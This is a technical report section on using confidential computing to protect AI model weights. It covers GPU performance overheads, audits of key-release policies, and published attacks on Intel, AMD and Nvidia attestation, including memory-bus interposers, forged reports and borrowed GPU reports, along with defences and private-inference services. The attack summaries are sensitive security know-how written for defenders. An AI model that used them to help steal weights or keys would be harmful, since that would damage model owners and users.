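- **Who can change what the policy relies on?** The service compares each report with reference values, such as the measurements of approved software. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for containers, the platform operator helps to register these values. If the weights have to be safe from that operator, the model owner should confirm the values independently, for example with a reproducible build. The same question applies to the service's own software, its root certificates and its cache of revoked certificates.
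- **Can anyone decrypt without an attestation?** Owners may add exceptions for emergencies, backups or research. One forgotten exception is enough for an attacker.
- **Can the people who control the policy also reach the encrypted weights?** An attacker who takes over such an account has everything needed for the theft. Nvidia's division of roles gives the key-release authority no administrative access to the host or the virtual machine by default.
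- **Why is each measurement still on the list?** Every entry should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. The auditor can start a retired version with dummy weights and confirm that the service refuses it.
- **What happens when someone tries?** With the owner's permission, an administrator can attempt to add an unapproved measurement to a test policy alone. The auditor should see whether the system blocks the change, how soon an alert appears and whether the administrator can delete the record.

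## Measuring the cost in speed

Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's arithmetic, because the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. It adds delay when commands or data pass between the CPU and the GPU, or from one GPU to another. The loss of speed depends on the model, the length of the requests and, above all, the serving software. Published results range from no measurable loss to 88%.

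Most tests measure throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second across all its users. Throughput determines how many GPUs a developer has to buy. Tests also measure latency, the time a single user waits.

### Where the time goes

A GPU works only on commands from the CPU, and producing one token can take nearly 200 of them. In confidential mode, each command takes longer to submit. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai, the company behind Kettle, measured the delay on a Blackwell B200. Submitting one command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, a difference of about 12 microseconds.

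Large transfers between the CPU and the GPU also slow down, because software has to encrypt them. In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured 55.3 gigabytes per second on an H100 without confidential mode and 5.8 with it. Asad and Grunseid reached about 10 gigabytes per second on a B200. Extra CPU threads did not help, because each GPU's encrypted connection runs on a single processor core. If the whole model fits in GPU memory, the slowdown matters little, since prompts and answers are small.

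On Blackwell, encryption also slows the NVLink connections between GPUs. These connections lose roughly 10% to 18% of their bandwidth, and a small write from one GPU to another takes 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

Starting a server takes longer too. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that attesting a confidential virtual machine and its H200 GPU took 1.16 seconds on average. The verifier ran on the same machine and skipped one signature check, so a real key-release service would probably need longer. The server then has to load the weights. If eight GPUs share a terabyte, each receives 125 gigabytes, which takes at least 12.5 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 2.4 seconds at the normal speed of about 52 gigabytes per second.

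A delay of this size is trivial for a server that then runs for days, but an operator that keeps switching models faces it at every switch. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested an H100 that swapped several models in and out of memory. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, which means the mode reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. They attribute this mainly to encryption during loading.

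### Why small models and short tasks lose more

The delay in submitting commands adds a roughly fixed time to each step, so it takes up a larger share of a short step than of a long one. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, for example, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran one request at a time on an H100. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 6.85% of its throughput, and a 70-billion-parameter one lost nothing measurable.

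Their figures imply that the small model needed 7.56 milliseconds per token without protection and 8.11 with it, a difference of 0.55 milliseconds. The large model needed about 403 milliseconds per token, so the same delay would slow it by 0.14%, too little to show up in the test.

However, the large model was unusually slow. The researchers had compressed it to 4 bits per weight to fit it on one GPU, and it produced only 2.5 tokens per second. If it had produced 50, the same delay would have reduced its speed by almost 3%. The near-zero slowdown therefore doesn't show that large models always run at full speed in confidential mode.

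Batching, or handling many requests in one step, reduces the loss because the requests share the fixed delay. In the same study, the small model's loss fell to 3.22% when the server processed as many requests as it could. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) reports losses of 4% to 8% on H100s, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts.

Serving software has become faster since 2024, so each step is shorter and a fixed delay takes up a larger share of it. Blackwell also added encryption between GPUs, and single-GPU tests don't measure the slowdown this causes. However, developers have started to adapt the software to confidential mode.

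### The Blackwell benchmark

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid published results from a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without confidential computing on the same hardware and disks. The table gives the main results as a share of normal throughput.

| Workload | GPUs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 | 34–39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM, 8 requests at a time | 1 | 33.5% |
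| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard SGLang without overlap | 1 | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, 256-token answers | 1 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| The same | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, 256-token answers | 8 | 14.4% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 10% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 12% |
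| The same, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 20% |

SGLang is a serving program similar to vLLM. It normally saves time by preparing the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one. After each step, it copies the new tokens back to the CPU. In confidential mode this copy holds up the program, so the GPU has to wait. With 64 simultaneous requests, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%. The main patch moves the copying to a separate thread so that SGLang can continue.

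The loss "before" the patch was measured on an 8-billion-parameter model and the loss "after" it on a 72-billion-parameter model, which would probably have lost less anyway. But the study also reports that the patch cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matches the unprotected speed. These times are close to those of the 8-billion-parameter model, so the patch probably helps small models too. With the patch, the 72-billion-parameter model still lost a median of 1.2% of its speed across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and 6.5% in the worst case.

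The other important remedy is to submit fewer commands. A feature called CUDA graphs records a sequence of GPU operations, which the CPU can start with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with an artificial program that needed 181 commands per step. Confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent the commands one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it used a single graph.

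Real serving software usually records only parts of a step. vLLM still sent about 185 commands per step for the 9-billion-parameter model. At an extra 12 microseconds each, these commands should add about 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds. This match is good evidence that the commands, rather than the encryption of bulk data, cause most of the slowdown on a single GPU.

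With several GPUs, most of the remaining loss comes from NVLink. Developers often split each layer of a model among the GPUs, which then combine their results after every layer. Reading a prompt produces a lot of this traffic at once, and the GPUs have to wait for it, while generating a token produces much less. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 therefore lost 14.4% with short answers but about 3% with long ones. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and gave 94% of the throughput, because fewer GPUs had to exchange results.

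### Nvidia's 98% and independent tests

Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, states that confidential inference runs at up to 98% of normal performance. Its table covers 14 combinations of load and prompt length for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight-GPU B300 hardware, and only two of them reach 98%. The losses range from 1.0% to 7.5% and average 3.9%. Nvidia used patched software, so an operator with a standard release may lose more.

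The Blackwell benchmark gives similar figures, but Confidential.ai also has a commercial interest in confidential computing. Tests by other groups show larger losses, on older chips. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented an H100 from Google Cloud. They work at Anonym, a part of Mozilla. In their fixed-rate test, Mistral-7B lost 15.0% of its normal throughput and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 17.5%. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, confidential speed.)

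The larger model lost more here, which seems to contradict the earlier results. This is possibly because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so its steps are short. The researchers did not trace the cause. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token, but even without protection the average wait was between four and seven minutes, if the paper's units are right. The server was probably overloaded, so these waits are a poor guide to normal service.

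Schambach and colleagues, from TU Dresden and two companies, tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. They report a throughput overhead of 35.0% to 62.8%, smallest for the largest batches. The time between tokens rose by similar percentages, which suggests that they also divided the lost throughput by the confidential speed instead of the normal speed. If so, the loss was about 26% to 39% of normal throughput, close to the result for unpatched SGLang on Blackwell.

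Neither group reports using the patches, so these results are compatible with the low figures from Nvidia and Confidential.ai. The low figures still need confirmation from someone with no stake in the technology. Until then, a developer could plan for a speed loss of 3% to 8% on patched Blackwell servers and considerably more on anything else.

### Encrypting data before the GPU asks for it

The largest losses occur when a model doesn't fit in GPU memory. OPT-66B, an older open model, needs about 132 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. The server therefore keeps some layers in CPU memory and sends each one to the GPU when it is needed. Tan and colleagues found that confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88.2% in this case, because the GPU spent most of its time waiting for encrypted weights.

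Their program, PipeLLM, encrypts data in advance:

1. It observes the order in which the serving software sends data to the GPU and predicts what will come next. This is easy for weights, because the software uses the layers in a fixed order.
2. It encrypts the predicted data while the GPU is still computing. Because the encryption depends on the message count, PipeLLM also has to predict the number that each message will have.
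3. It blocks changes to the original data. If the serving software tries to change it, PipeLLM notices and discards the outdated encrypted copy.
4. When the software requests the transfer, PipeLLM checks that the prediction was right and sends the encrypted copy immediately.

If the predicted number is too high, PipeLLM sends one-byte dummy messages until the count reaches it. If the number is too low, PipeLLM must encrypt the data again. PipeLLM keeps each encrypted copy in the virtual machine's private memory until it has checked the prediction, so the host never has access to a copy encrypted with the wrong number.

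PipeLLM reduced the loss to less than 19.6%. It also reduced the loss from 33–53% to 5–14% for OPT-30B, which fits on the GPU but leaves so little room for the intermediate results of many conversations that the server has to move some of them out and back. When the researchers made PipeLLM predict the order wrong every time, performance dropped by only 8.3%. The remaining loss comes mainly from the link, which reached only about 40 gigabytes per second in confidential mode even without the delay from encryption.

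If the server encrypted the weights once and sent the same encrypted copy each time, an attacker could recognise repeated data or replay an old message. PipeLLM avoids this, although the host can tell from its dummy messages when the server is moving data and how often predictions fail. Tan and colleagues say the security implications need further research. A developer with enough GPU memory for its models and conversations doesn't need PipeLLM and should keep everything on the GPUs.

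### How many more GPUs a fleet needs

If confidential mode costs a fraction *L* of throughput, a developer needs *N* / (1 − *L*) protected GPUs to match *N* unprotected ones. For a fleet of 10,000:

| Loss | Extra GPUs |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 152 |
| 2% | 204 |
| 3% | 309 |
| 7% | 753 |
| 15% | 1,765 |
| 39% | 6,393 |

For a fleet of this size, software that reduces the loss from 39% to 2% saves about 6,200 GPUs, and the money saved would pay for a lot of engineering. When a paper divides the loss in speed by the confidential speed, the result is the percentage of extra GPUs needed, so the 17.7% that Wang and colleagues report for Mistral-7B means 1,770 more GPUs.

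The developer should size its GPU fleet using the throughput loss at peak load, because that is when it needs the most GPUs. In the Mozilla test, the throughput of Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 without it, a difference that a test at low load would have missed. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity on similar H100 systems. More GPUs can restore the fleet's throughput, but they do not remove the delay that confidential mode adds to each step.

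### What remains unmeasured, and how to run a test

None of these studies reports the loss of speed for training across many servers. The training results for Blackwell come from eight GPUs in one server. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that GPUs training together exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights, more often than input data is transferred, and in large volumes. In a frontier training run, thousands of GPUs make these exchanges. According to Asad and Grunseid, current confidential mode also stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so traffic between servers must go through the CPU and its slow encrypted link. The loss could therefore be well above the 10% to 20% for a single server.

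The same obstacle affects models too large for one server, and services that read prompts on one server and generate answers on another. The studies do not cover Vera Rubin racks, TPUs or Trainium chips either.

A laboratory should therefore test its own models and traffic:

- **Change only the confidential setting.** Both runs should use the same machine, model files and software versions. The protected run should have the settings that the key-release service will require. Wang and colleagues tested with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, switched off.
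- **Replay real traffic.** The test should include bursts and the usual mix of prompt and answer lengths, and raise the load until throughput stops increasing.
- **Restart between runs and repeat them.** An earlier program had left a GPU in a faulty state in one of Asad and Grunseid's runs, which made a 2% loss look like 16%. Single runs also varied by about 2 percentage points.
- **Use a reliable clock.** Nvidia restricts the GPU's usual event timers in confidential mode to prevent timing attacks, and they can even return negative times. Total throughput, measured with an ordinary clock, avoids this problem.
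- **Record the slowest responses.** The Mozilla test gives averages and medians, which can hide long delays for a few users.
- **Time the start-up separately.** This should run from switching on the virtual machine to the first token, including attestation, key release and loading. The result shows how quickly the laboratory could add servers during a surge or restart them after a security fix.

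## Judging the risk from attackers with physical access

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing in Intel and AMD servers: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker opens a server and fits a small device between a memory module and its slot. The equipment costs less than $1,000. A key extracted from one server can also help an attacker obtain a developer's weights without physical access to that developer's servers.

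### Three attacks on encrypted memory

A server's processor encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory modules over wires called the memory bus, so someone who taps the bus sees the data only as ciphertext. However, memory addresses can travel unencrypted. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues used these addresses to work out which parts of its memory an enclave was using. In *Poster*, a summary of their own TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite the earlier paper for an equipment cost of about $170,000. They built their own equipment for less than $1,000.

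Battering RAM is cheaper still, with a device that costs less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. The device makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address. The team did something similar in 2024 with memory modules that misreported their size, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The new device becomes active only after the server has started, so a check at start-up doesn't detect it.

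WireTap and TEE.fail only listen to the bus and do not change anything on it.

| Attack | Hardware | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to read and change SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 5th-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key valid for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

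TEE.fail works on DDR5, the newer type of memory, so it affects current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

The TEE.fail equipment can monitor only one memory channel, and an Intel server with TDX has at least 16. The attacker therefore also needs control of the operating system's kernel, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out. A service provider already has that control as well as physical access, but a burglar would also have to break into the software.

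Schneier on Security estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. In the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a developer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, estimates about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap. When the researchers published TEE.fail, The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it in a real attack.

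### How encrypted memory reveals repetitions

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes. In simplified form, a block of data *P* at address *a* becomes the ciphertext

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*ₐ) ⊕ *T*ₐ

where *E* is AES encryption with the processor's secret key and *T*ₐ is a value that depends on the address. Because of *T*ₐ, the same data looks different at two different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes between one write and the next, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. AES-GCM avoids this in the stored weights file by using a new nonce for each message.

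An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats. This is harmless if the value could be almost anything, but many variables in a program can take only a few values. A setting that is either on or off produces two ciphertexts, and an observer who learns what one means also knows the other. Cryptographic software often processes a secret key in short pieces, each with few possible values, so the repetitions can reveal the whole key piece by piece.

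Model weights are a poor target for this method because a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, and their combined value rarely repeats. Calculations with the weights can still leak information. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights through repeated ciphertexts. But on a GPU server, those calculations happen mostly on the GPU, and an H100's memory traffic does not cross the bus that these attacks tap.

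For a developer that serves its model from GPUs, the greater danger is the theft of cryptographic keys. Battering RAM is a partial exception because it lets an attacker read protected CPU memory directly, and the attacker could use it to copy the weights while the server loads them.

### One compromised chip can vouch for a false enclave

Each Intel processor has a key that authenticates its SGX and TDX attestations, and Intel issues a certificate for that key. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, which let them sign reports with any contents. According to the Ritual developer, the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

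If a key-release service accepts any genuine Intel processor that reports an approved measurement, an attacker can buy a server, extract its signing key at home, and use it to sign a forged report. The report contains the approved measurement, the service's fresh challenge and the attacker's own public key. Its signature traces back to Intel, so every check succeeds, and the service encrypts the data key with the attacker's public key and sends it. The attacker can do this without running an enclave or entering the developer's data centre, so the guards there would not notice the attack.

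The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the service. A service that accepts requests only from the developer's network is therefore harder to attack than one on the public internet, although an intruder in that network could relay the attacker's request.

AMD keeps its attestation key in a separate security processor. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists only Intel's SGX and TDX as examples of TEEs that hold this key in main memory. On AMD's Zen 5, TEE.fail instead extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. The attack worked even with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding switched on, because that feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone who taps the memory bus. In a model enclave, a similar attack could target the private key that the enclave uses to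 receive the data key.

### Borrowed GPU reports

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's attestation, although the researchers did not break an Nvidia chip. They passed off a GPU report from a different computer as their own. The report proved that a genuine GPU in confidential mode existed somewhere, but did not tie that GPU to a particular virtual machine. Together with a forged TDX report, this let them pass Nvidia's attestation while running programs without TEE protection.

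If an attacker forges the CPU's report, the virtual machine may not contain the approved software that would check the GPU. A key-release service that requires both reports doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can forge the CPU's report and borrow a genuine GPU report.

A GPU report could prevent this by including a value that identifies the virtual machine's encrypted connection to the GPU, if the verifier could also trust the CPU's report. As of October 2026, Nvidia does not appear to have announced a fix. Until it does, a developer can record the identity of each GPU it owns and the server that contains it, and reject any other pairing of GPU and server. An attacker would then need access to one of the developer's own GPUs to borrow a report.

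### What the chip makers promise

Intel considers WireTap and Battering RAM outside the scope of its memory encryption and did not plan to assign them a CVE, the usual identifier for a security flaw. It points to a 2021 publication that already described this limit. Its encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

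This position makes sense for a customer who trusts a cloud provider's building and staff but worries about hackers and other customers. It doesn't help a model owner who wants protection from the provider. At SL4, RAND requires the TEE to withstand physical attack. By the makers' own account, current Intel and AMD servers do not meet that requirement. A developer with its own data centre can add guards for extra protection, but they do not make the processor compliant.

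Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, goes further in remarks quoted by the Ritual developer. She calls treating the host as untrusted a bad threat model, since no security layer has ever been unbreakable. She thinks confidential computing is meant to make it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data. She also argues that no provider would order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

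Her argument resembles Hodak's reply to Habryka about theft by cloud companies, and it is persuasive for ordinary commercial data. It is weaker for weights that a state badly wants, because the state could place its own agent in a data centre without the company's knowledge or secretly compel the company to cooperate. The Ritual developer suggests that the US government could obtain chip keys through national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. This is speculative, as the developer admits, because it assumes that chip makers keep those keys and that such a letter would cover them.

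### Attacks that need no physical access

Some attacks on the same chips need only control of the host's software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors use to derive their attestation keys. Milan was the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker must replace the server's firmware but can do this through the server's remote-management controller, so a cloud administrator could carry out the attack without entering the data centre.

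The secret matters because AMD uses it to distinguish old firmware from new. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root seed *k*₂₅₅ and repeatedly applies a one-way hash function *H*:

*k*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ)

Firmware with version number 10 receives a key derived from *k*₁₀. It can calculate *k*₉ but cannot reverse the hash to find *k*₁₁. An attacker who breaks version 10 should therefore be unable to pose as version 11. But an attacker who obtains *k*₂₅₅ can calculate every key and forge a report for any version, even one that AMD has fully updated.

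Shen and Qin first exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, and then a lack of write protection around the seed. AMD replied in April 2026 that the second problem required no action because the attack depends on the first flaw. This answer is weak because versioned keys are meant to prevent a flaw in old firmware from endangering reports from updated machines, and the attack defeats that purpose. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. A cautious model owner should refuse to release keys to Milan processors, whatever firmware version they report.

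Researchers have found many other flaws in SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin's examples include RMPocalypse (2025), which lets a hypervisor corrupt the table that records the owner of each page of memory, and Fabricked and StackWarp (both 2026). AMD can fix such flaws with new firmware or microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor) and raise the version number, so that a key-release service can reject machines without the fix. Intel's TDX has had similar problems. Unmitigated Risk lists TDXdown and Heckler, both from 2024.

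BadAML, a 2025 attack, bypasses the measured program. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain code, which the virtual machine's kernel runs with access to private memory. If the measurement omits the tables, a malicious host can insert code and the attestation will still look normal. According to the Ritual developer, Google's cloud did not publish signed reference values for these tables. An auditor should check that the measurement covers the tables or that the virtual machine ignores any code in them.

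The evidence on Nvidia's GPUs is less direct. *PAGE404* (2026) describes leaks between customers who share a GH200, which combines Nvidia's Grace CPU with a Hopper GPU. A spy could tell ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy by observing how the hardware moves data between the two chips' memory. Two cooperating programs in separate partitions could exchange 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. At that speed, a malicious program inside an enclave could leak a 32-byte key in 0.03 seconds, but a terabyte of weights would take about 30 years.

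Nvidia lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace, so these results don't show that its confidential mode leaks. They are still a reason not to share a GPU between a sensitive model and other customers' programs. *GPUBreach* (2026) presents another kind of attack, which gains higher privileges on a GPU using Rowhammer, a technique that accesses one row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A model owner should ask Nvidia whether this attack works in confidential mode.

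In October 2026, Nvidia and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a compromised AI system. Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that such a compromise could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. This is a vendor's report, since Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware and hardware. The report's summary does not specify whether confidential computing was switched on, so the demonstration is not evidence for or against enclaves.

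### Guards and lists of accepted machines

Large cloud providers guard their buildings well. The Ritual developer describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live server and leave with the results, and each step might attract attention. But a dishonest technician may need only a few minutes at the machine. Guards also cannot prevent an attacker from extracting a key from a chip somewhere else.

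A list of accepted chips addresses that second problem. Every server processor with a TEE has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the maker's certificate. Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, works as follows:

1. When the organisation installs a server, it reads the identifier from data that the chip maker has signed.
2. The organisation signs a certificate for that identifier with its own key.
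3. When the server requests the key to the weights, the key-release service carries out its usual checks on the attestation.
4. The service then compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the organisation's certificate, and refuses the request if they differ.

A forged report fails at step 4 because the chip maker's certificate ties a stolen attestation key to the chip it came from, and that chip is not on the list. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Designs that also rely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip or a software version of one, take 300 to 550 milliseconds. Since a server requests the key only when it starts, the difference hardly matters for a model that takes many seconds to load.

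TEE Anchor is a prototype, but Intel has a similar mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The Ritual developer wrote that the tools for Intel's mechanism had not yet shipped, but according to Sakurai, Intel was distributing the mechanism with its attestation software for SGX and TDX by September 2026. It does not cover AMD processors. A developer that runs its own servers and key-release service could also keep a simple list of identifiers.

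The list does not help if an attacker extracted the key from a listed chip, either after installation or by intercepting the server before delivery. Intel lets owners reset a processor's attestation identity when they install it, which makes reports under the old identity useless. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with access to the organisation's own machines.

After TEE.fail, blockchain networks adopted similar restrictions. Some had let anyone with a valid attestation join, which the WireTap paper recommended against. According to the Ritual developer, every network that published a response either already had further checks on its operators or added them.

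### Proof of location and revocation

A model owner who rents servers usually cannot inspect and list them, but the cloud provider can sign a statement that a virtual machine is running on the provider's own hardware. Microsoft's Azure provides such a statement. AMD offers cloud providers an attestation key, the VLEK, which ties a report to a particular provider. On Google's cloud, the provider signs a certificate for each virtual machine's TPM, which Rezabek et al. (2026) count as a partial signal. The Ritual developer found no Google signature that tied a TDX or SEV-SNP report to the company's hardware, but had heard that Google was working on one.

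*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes strengthening the link by connecting the TEE's attestation to a TPM that the provider has certified. An alliance with the same name keeps a registry of chips and their locations. When the Ritual developer wrote the post, only the registry's first level, in which people verify the hardware in person, was working.

Such proofs stop an attacker at home from posing as a machine in a guarded data centre. They offer no protection from the provider, which controls the building and, in most of these schemes, the signature. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly assume that the provider keeps the hardware intact and issues correct certificates.

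Extracting a key leaves no trace in later reports, so a stolen key can remain valid for a long time before anyone revokes it. An organisation that issues its own certificates can at least revoke one immediately, without waiting for the chip maker. Revoking every vulnerable chip would be impractical, because the weakness affects nearly all current server processors with a TEE.

### Better memory encryption

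Integrity checks let the processor detect altered memory. Intel offers them on 5th-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with P-cores, and recommends them against attacks like Battering RAM. They do not help against WireTap or TEE.fail, which read data passing between the processor and memory without altering it.

To hide repetitions, the processor must encrypt the same data differently on each write. This requires a counter for each block of memory, and the processor must also protect the counters from tampering. With a 7-byte counter for every 64-byte block, for example, a terabyte of memory would need about 109 gigabytes of counters. Intel's servers therefore use the simpler encryption. Intel's SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with each write, but it supported only up to 512 megabytes of protected memory, and Intel has since discontinued it.

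Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing chips with a microcode update. As of 2026, Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic. Software can hide some repetitions by adding random data to sensitive values, but TEE.fail predicts that this will be expensive.

| Defence | Main gap | Availability in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded data centres | The provider and its staff, and chips elsewhere | In use |
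| Lists of accepted chips | Keys stolen from a listed chip | Intel's endorsements for SGX and TDX; TEE Anchor is a prototype |
| Proof of location | The provider itself | Azure and AMD's VLEK; partial on Google's cloud |
| Revocation | Thefts that nobody has noticed | In use |
| Integrity-checked memory | Devices that only listen | 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 with P-cores |
| Encryption that changes with every write | Attacks inside the chip | Not on current Intel or AMD servers |

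A developer with its own data centre can combine several of these measures. It can reset each processor's identity on arrival, keep a list of its CPUs and GPUs, run the key-release service on a private network and require two people to be present whenever a server is open. An outsider would then have to get past the building's security to use any of the three memory attacks.

A developer that rents servers from a provider it does not trust has no comparable option, because the provider's staff have physical access even to listed machines in a certified location. It could ask for a locked area with its own guards and cameras. Without one, the developer should assume that a determined provider could obtain the key to the weights, and should keep its most sensitive models elsewhere.

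## Current use for private user data and for models on customers' hardware

Apple, Meta and Google run AI models for the public in enclaves, mainly to keep users' data private. Products that protect a closed model on someone else's hardware are less mature. Nvidia has published a design, and the confidential computing company OPAQUE has released a preview of a standard.

As of October 2026, no frontier laboratory appears to have stated that all its production weights run under confidential computing. OpenAI said in 2024 that AI infrastructure would need trusted computing, and in 2025 Anthropic called its work early research. Google and Meta use enclaves for particular features, and their published promises about these features concern users' data. Laboratories often keep their defences secret and may have gone further than they say, but outsiders can't check that.

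### Three services that hide prompts from their operator

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on a user's device. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have a model summarise their messages, which end-to-end encryption otherwise hides from Meta. Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models on requests from phones such as the Pixel.

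All three services treat the operator's own administrators as possible attackers. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires the service to process messages without giving Meta, WhatsApp or any third party access to them. Apple left remote shells and interactive debugging out of its servers, according to a passage quoted by Gruber (2024). An Apple engineer fixing an outage therefore can't use these tools to look at a user's request.

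Meta and Google also hide who sent a request. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), WhatsApp requests pass through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly can see the user's network address but can't read the request, and Meta receives the request without the address. This makes it hard for an attacker who breaks into one server to find a particular person's messages.

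| Service | Chips | What checks the server's software before the user's data reaches it | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own; since 2026 also Intel and Nvidia chips at Google | The user's device | Published software images, research tools |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors, Nvidia GPUs | The WhatsApp app | A public log of approved software, two audit reports |
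| Google Private AI Compute | Processors with enclaves, Google's TPUs | Google's own servers | A public list of software hashes, a summary of one review |

In June 2026 Apple began to extend its service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several precautions in case the confidential computing hardware fails. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the fleet. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who could forge Intel's reports would still need to defeat another company's chip. A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys and accepts no outside input. These precautions would be equally useful for protecting weights. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

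### What outsiders can verify

Apple gives outsiders the most to examine. In a 2024 announcement quoted by Willison (2024), it promised to publish the software image of every production build and to enforce this promise through users' devices. Researchers can also test live servers in a special research mode and earn rewards for the flaws they find. Apple doesn't appear to have published a commissioned audit. In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits judged the original design far better than many others, but it relied on Apple's description and had not tested the system.

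Meta records its approved software images in a log run by Cloudflare, another internet company. Researchers can't fully confirm what the images contain because Meta's builds are not completely reproducible.

Google publishes a hash of each program before the program handles any requests. The hash identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. The user's phone also doesn't check the enclave's attestation itself, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. The phone encrypts its request with a key that a Google key store holds. The key store decrypts the request only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

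Anderson and colleagues conclude that this design protects users well against a rogue administrator, but not if Google "as a whole organization" decides to read their data. Google could make Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server that copies each request. The reviewers consider this power unavoidable because Google builds the chips and could hide a leak in them. Their argument is sound for the chips, but a false token would be much cheaper to produce than a redesigned chip and probably easier to conceal. Google says it will let experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases, which would make a false token riskier to use.

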